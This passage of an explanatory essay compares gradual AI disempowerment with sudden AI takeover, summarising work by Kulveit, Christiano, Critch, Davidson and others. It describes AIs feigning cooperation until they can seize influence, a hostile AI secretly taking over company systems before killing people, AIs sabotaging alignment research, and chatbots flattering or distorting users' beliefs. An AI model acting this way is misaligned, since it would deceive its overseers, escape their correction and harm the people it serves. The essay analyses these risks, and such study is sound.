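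Cotra and Lee's disagreement about robots would hardly matter if a superintelligence could build replicators within a year or two. Otherwise, the superintelligence might depend on human workers for ten years, as Cotra expects, or fifty, as Lee does, and those workers could stop working for it at any time during that period.

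## Gradual loss of human control compared with sudden attack

An AI planning a sudden attack would have to deceive people for as long as it needed their labour, but gradual disempowerment requires no deception. Companies, governments and ordinary people hand over work and decisions because AI does them better or more cheaply, and eventually they can't take them back. The fullest account of how this might happen is *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). It assumes no sudden leap in AI's abilities and no AI that seeks power. They presented a version at a machine-learning conference later that year under the title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

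### Why institutions serve people

Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people have some deliberate control over them, through voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. These institutions have also never been able to run without people, which Kulveit and his co-authors think may be a more important reason, though a less visible one.

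Customers in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and they can pay for it because somebody needs their work too. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. A state needs people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator depends on police who will obey orders, so he can't treat them or their families too badly. Ideas and customs also need people to hold and practise them, so a belief that killed everyone who held it would soon disappear.

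AI could remove all these kinds of dependence. A company that waits for human approval may lose to one that lets AI decide, and companies can copy an AI far faster than they can train a person. Young people might then stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which would make AI even more necessary. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse to fire on a crowd. If AIs produced and passed on most of a society's culture, a harmful ideology could outlive the people it harmed. Collins, in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, summarizes another 2025 work, *The Intelligence Curse* by Drago and Laine, as arguing that states and companies that don't need people won't care about them.

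The evidence for the cultural part is thin. Kulveit and his co-authors give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies can now easily imitate it. Sydney first spread because people found it entertaining, although it survives partly because machines reproduce it well.

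### A government that no longer needs its taxpayers

A hypothetical example shows how the state's incentives could change. A country produces 100 units of goods and services a year, of which workers receive 60 and company owners 40. The government taxes both at 30 per cent. AI then triples production, while wages fall to 5 per cent of the total.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
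| Profits | 40 | 285 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 4.5 |
| Tax from profits | 12 | 85.5 |
| Revenue lost if wages fall by a fifth | 12% | 1% |
| Revenue lost if a tenth of profits move abroad | 4% | 9.5% |

The government now has three times as much revenue, and could replace all the lost take-home pay with 35 per cent of it. But it has much less financial reason to look after its citizens. If it neglected schools and hospitals until wages fell by a fifth, it would lose 1 per cent of its revenue, compared with 12 per cent before. Offending the AI companies has become more than twice as costly.

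Kulveit and his co-authors compare such a government to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue. Citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered its first large oil field in 1969, and it still is. But unlike a fully automated state, Norway still needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials.

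Citizens of the made-up country can still vote, so they could elect a government that shares the money. But they would have only the vote to rely on, because a general strike would hardly affect production, and a government with automated surveillance and police might stop a protest before it started.

### How one failure leads to another

People who hear this argument often answer that some other institution will protect them, a pattern Kulveit describes in a personal essay, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025). They say that the state will redistribute money if workers lose their wages, that democratic culture will correct the state if it stops responding to people, and that somebody will find an economic or political solution if culture goes wrong. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but all these institutions weaken at once because they all stop depending on people.

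The remedies can make matters worse. A government that pays everyone an income gains power over its citizens just when it needs them least. Companies can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Suppose the economy, the state and culture each had a 30 per cent chance of failing people. The chance of all three failing would be under 3 per cent if the failures were independent, but could be as high as 30 per cent if a single cause drove them all.

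The post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions the assumption by Kulveit and his co-authors that institutions serve people well enough today to correct their own mistakes. If that assumption is too generous, their proposed remedies may rely on an ability institutions don't have. The post also summarises a 2026 paper in which Subramanyam Sahoo describes a further mechanism: people delegate to AI because humans are slow, lose their own abilities through lack of practice, and then find it harder and harder to resist.

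### Christiano's whimper and bang

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described a slow catastrophe six years earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that training by trial and error works well only for goals that people can measure quickly. An AI can learn to reduce the number of reported crimes, but training one to prevent crime is much harder, because hiding crimes or discouraging complaints would also lower that number. Similarly, an AI can learn to persuade people more easily than it can learn to help them find out what is true.

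In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", people would correct the worst problems for a while by choosing better measures of success. Eventually that job would become too complicated for them, and they would leave it to AI as well. Christiano thought people might never all agree that something had gone wrong. They really would be getting richer, and any country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals.

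His account depends on AIs pursuing goals that are at least slightly wrong. Kulveit and his co-authors think people could lose control even if every AI did what its user asked, because the users are competing companies and governments.

Christiano's essay also describes a "bang". Some AIs might want influence for its own sake and behave well as long as that brought them more of it. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack could make many automated systems fail together, when people could no longer manage without them. The AIs would have nothing more to gain by cooperating. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people could not simply change their minds at that point. If they had delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, those employees would be far more powerful than humans and would not want to give the work back.

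A slow loss of control can prepare the way for a sudden attack. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023) describes this happening with an AI that is hostile from the start. The AI gives AI companies excellent advice, secretly takes over their systems and encourages them to automate the economy. It kills people only after that, perhaps with a virus and drones. The post dismisses nanotechnology as unnecessary and considers automating the economy harder than killing people. *AI 2027* has much the same structure.

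### Five kinds of intention

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or nearly all humans according to who intends to kill them. This could be a state, another institution such as a company, an individual or small group, an AI, or nobody.

They illustrate each case with a story. Automated armies retaliate against each other until a border incident becomes a world war, and a robotics company at war with its own government releases a disease. Terrorists rehearse an attack in a simulated world. An AI takes over the internet, wins a war with human allies, and later harvests living things, including people, to make carbon-based AI systems. The ending of this last story resembles grey goo, but the AI has already won by then, and humanity's defeat doesn't depend on nanobots in any of the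 five stories.

In the slow scenario, nobody intends to kill everyone. Robots become popular companions, gain legal rights, and join the workforce in 2030. They soon outnumber human customers and voters. Landowners find that solar panels pay better than crops, farming ends, and most of the remaining humans starve within a few years. The robots do kill some people deliberately, treating those who rebel as pests. The timetable is extremely fast, even compared with Cotra's forecast for robots.

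The classification is designed to cover every possible case, so it isn't evidence that any of them is likely. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling birth rates because it involves no killing. Such a decline may be the most peaceful way for gradual loss of control to end, if people come to prefer AI companions to having families.

### From losing influence to dying out

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction from a permanent collapse of civilisation and from a permanent loss of human influence, which people might survive in comfort. It argues that evidence for one outcome can't substitute for evidence for another. Anyone arguing that extinction would follow must explain why nobody would adapt, escape or recover.

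Kulveit and his co-authors make a similar distinction. In the milder version of their scenario, people grow richer while AI makes most of the decisions and the economy increasingly serves purposes other than human ones. In the more extreme version, AI-run companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers stop producing what humans need. They conclude only that this "could plausibly lead to human extinction". Christiano's "whimper" scenario ends with civilisation spreading to the stars and human values surviving as one weak influence among many, rather than with extinction.

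Keeping people alive need not be expensive. Farming makes up about 4 per cent of the world economy, so if the economy grew tenfold and food cost no more to produce, feeding everyone would take about 0.4 per cent. But farming also uses more than a third of the world's land, and the price of that land could rise steeply if machines could use it more profitably, in which case human survival would depend on whether anyone powerful still insisted on keeping people alive.

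*Stuxnet, not Skynet* compares humans in such a world with chimpanzees. According to the post, people have killed about 80 per cent of all chimps in a century through poaching, disease and the destruction of their forests, although killing them is illegal. Nobody planned this harm. The remaining chimps have lost all influence over their species' future, and they survive partly because people protect them.

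### Would owners and voters keep control?

In the most detailed criticism, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that some will still own the companies. If AIs can't own property, all the income goes to human owners. If AIs can earn money, competition may keep their pay low because they are easy to copy, and governments can tax what they earn. AI could also invest on people's behalf. Davidson thinks this leads to a small, extremely rich elite rather than a world where no human has power.

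Davidson has the same doubt about politics. The leaders of the United States, China and the biggest AI companies could ask honest, superintelligent advisers where events were heading, and they would be few enough to make a deal. He guessed that a world in which AI is aligned but all humans lose power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

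Kulveit replied in the comments that shares have value only while a state enforces property rights, so this answer again depends on the state. He also doubted that formal power would remain real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how much they collect or how it is spent. A government's AI might likewise serve the institution while the politicians nominally in charge approve whatever it recommends.

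Another reader pointed out that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, James II was overthrown, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to others. This is a strong objection to the idea that power could be lost without anyone noticing, because the British example now looks more like a violent takeover followed by a series of surrenders. The example still shows that a title can survive for centuries after the power is gone.

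They also disagreed about culture. Davidson expected people with money to pay for films, news and companions that were good for them, and others to copy those who flourished. Kulveit answered that culture shapes what people want. He thought anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no money could influence the opinions of Elon Musk, the richest person in the world. Davidson replied that humans would own the AIs that produced the culture. This is true, but the owners of a social media company don't always want what is best for its users.

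Wide ownership is not guaranteed either. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with an AI adviser. A public sale of shares would solve that problem, but people without savings would still own nothing.

### Could aligned AI defend people?

Davidson thinks it might be a mistake *not* to hand decisions to an aligned AI, since people are often selfish and incompetent. He also doubts that AI would stay partly aligned for long, because millions of AIs could be researching alignment while people slowly lost influence. Those AIs would either make rapid progress or be so badly misaligned that they sabotaged the work, which would be a case of the familiar scenario in which an AI seeks power.

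Kulveit responds by asking whom the AI obeys. A superintelligence will probably be built by a powerful company or government, rather than be a loyal servant that someone runs in a garage. By then, weaker AIs will have spent years changing how that institution works. An AI could obey such an institution perfectly and do nothing for the people the institution no longer needs.

Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the slow scenario and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his version, companies know how to make truthful AI but don't sell it, because customers prefer AI that flatters them and their political side. Governments also want AI that justifies their policies. As a result, few people receive a clear warning, and most of those who do take it as an insult. He still didn't find this very likely, because employees have strong reasons to want truthful AI for their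 own use.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises writers on gradual disempowerment for describing societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. The feedback loops they describe all make matters worse, although people have historically organised against new technologies, changed the laws and sometimes fought. Jedlička thinks the greatest upheaval may come from the *expectation* of very powerful AI, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. The public alarm of September 2026 and the proposals in the US Congress for an AI kill switch or ban fit this description quite well.

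Opposition makes a steady loss of human control less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. Frightened governments might buy more automated weapons, for example. Opposition also has to come early enough, since a strike by power-station workers is a serious threat only while power stations need workers.

### What anyone has measured

A fall in the share of national income that goes to workers would be the obvious sign of a gradual loss of control. When Kulveit and his co-authors wrote, that share was still close to its long-term level in the United States, so the central process in their argument had not yet appeared there. They recommend measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour and ordinary capital, and measuring the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. They also recommend tracking how complicated laws become and how much of popular culture humans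 still create.

The best direct data are about individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But if the same rate applied to ChatGPT and each of its 800 million weekly users had one conversation a week, there could be hundreds of thousands of such cases weekly.

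In one pattern, users asked Claude exactly what to write in romantic messages and when to send them, then came back for the next instruction. In another, users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Some people later regretted messages Claude had written for them.

Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That trend comes only from conversations where users chose to give feedback, so it may reflect a change in who responded. Users also rated the moderate and severe cases higher than the average conversation, which supports Davidson's worry that the market will reward AI that tells people what they want to hear.

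Two of the paper's four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They and their colleagues suggest that people who rely heavily on AI may outcompete those who don't, so that important work reflects human values less and less. The study doesn't test this. A person who lets a chatbot manage their romantic relationship has lost some independence, but the economy, the courts and the army still depend on people.

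### The two routes side by side

The slow route needs less speculative technology than the nanobot route, but its path to extinction is less direct.

| | Gradual disempowerment | Nanobot attack |
|---|---|---|
| Technology required | AI and robots that do most work better or more cheaply than people | A superintelligence, and replicators that may be impossible |
| Dependence on a single AI's intentions | None, since competition between people and institutions could be enough | Almost total |
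| Warning time | Years or decades, though people may miss the signs | Perhaps years while the AI develops the machines, but possibly none after their release |
| Chance of reversal | Good at first, then lower as people lose money, skills and bargaining power | Almost none once the machines have spread |
| Does it end in extinction? | Possibly, after several further steps | Yes, if it works as described |
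| Evidence available today | People already delegate some work and decisions to AI, but still run the main institutions | Bacteria replicate, and one company has placed carbon atoms on silicon |

Davidson argues that the long warning time is a reason to leave much of the work on this problem until later, when people will understand it better and have stronger AI to help. But a slow change can be hard to recognise, and there may be no obvious time to raise the alarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not notice a series of small losses of control until they had already given up their authority. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as the combined effect of many AIs, with no single defining event.

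### Safeguards

Keeping people necessary would help against both gradual loss of control and sudden attack. If a hostile AI needs workers to run its power stations, it can't safely kill them, and a government can't ignore workers who could shut off the country's power. Cotra's proposal to track how many people AI still depends on would therefore be useful whichever danger came first. Slower automation of AI research would also help, by making a sudden leap to superintelligence less likely and giving voters and courts more time to adapt. AI that tells the truth even when its owner would prefer something else would help against both dangers too.

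Alignment would help more against a sudden attack than against a gradual loss of control. An AI that reliably did what its makers wanted would not launch a nanobot attack unless they told it to. Kulveit and his co-authors think such reliability would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, because each AI could follow its instructions while society as a whole moved away from what people need. Similarly, an off switch might stop a hostile AI that had not yet spread, but people would hardly dare use it on systems that ran their farms and hospitals.

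Some precautions apply only to nanobots or similar weapons. Companies that make proteins and DNA to order can check for suspicious requests, robotic laboratories can inspect their records, and governments can monitor the air for unusual dust. These measures would not stop citizens from gradually losing influence over a government that no longer needed their taxes.

Other measures apply mainly to the slow route. Kulveit and his co-authors suggest taxing AI's earnings to support human work, requiring people to oversee critical decisions, and limiting what AIs may own. Davidson suggests giving everyone money that they must invest and letting them spend only the returns, so that their income wouldn't depend on new payments every year. Critch wants to strengthen industries that serve humans but not machines, such as medicine, farming and education. He has a stake in that advice because his company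 is a healthcare start-up.

Most of these measures cost money, and the more they cost, the more companies and countries will try to avoid them. Kulveit and his co-authors expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Nobody knows how much delegation is too much, either. *The Many Paths to Permanent Disempowerment*, a 2025 project that four of these researchers supervised, proposes to look for the point at which the number of AIs, and the differences in how well aligned they are, would cause people to lose their influence permanently.

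Protection against one danger can also increase the other. A state that monitored every laboratory for secret weapons would be better at catching a hostile AI, but if it used AI for the monitoring, it would also depend less on its people.

### Which would come first?

Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls gradual loss of control the baseline, meaning what will happen if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first. People who find it more credible than a sudden attack can point out that it needs no secret plan or undiscovered chemistry. Companies already want cheaper labour and armies want faster weapons.

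Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, gave a 35 per cent chance that people will lose control of one of the first very capable AIs and die out as a result. He gave a further 50 per cent chance that they will survive that stage but then gradually hand the Earth over to AI, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050. These figures imply that if humanity survives the first danger, it has a 77 per cent chance of dying out from the second.

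That estimate is much higher than most. It depends heavily on what Critch calls "successionism", a willingness to let machines replace humanity. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he believes that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, feel this way. He expects a similar share of the public to tolerate the change and to gain power from it. But an informal impression of AI developers is weak evidence about everyone else, and the other 90 per cent or more would have strong reason to resist.

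Even Critch thinks a sudden loss of control would come first, if it came at all. In a comment on another copy of the post, *my theory of change for working in ai healthtech*, he wrote that if everyone were dead by 2035, a sudden loss of control would be the more likely cause. Kulveit also grants that his scenario matters most if no rapid loss of control happens first, and he considers the risk of a rapid loss "unacceptably high". Christiano expected very fast progress to look more like the traditional story of a single AI that takes its makers by surprise, because companies would not have time to spread AI through the economy.

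The disagreement is therefore largely about speed. Suppose the slow route takes 20 years. If the chance of a sudden catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, there is an 82 per cent chance that the slow process will finish before one happens. At 5 per cent a year, the chance is 36 per cent. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 makes the sudden danger more pressing, though such an AI would still have to find a way to attack, and nanobots are only one possibility.

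If Lee is right that AI will depend on manual workers for decades, both routes will probably take longer, and those workers will keep some bargaining power in the meantime. Office workers might lose theirs much sooner.
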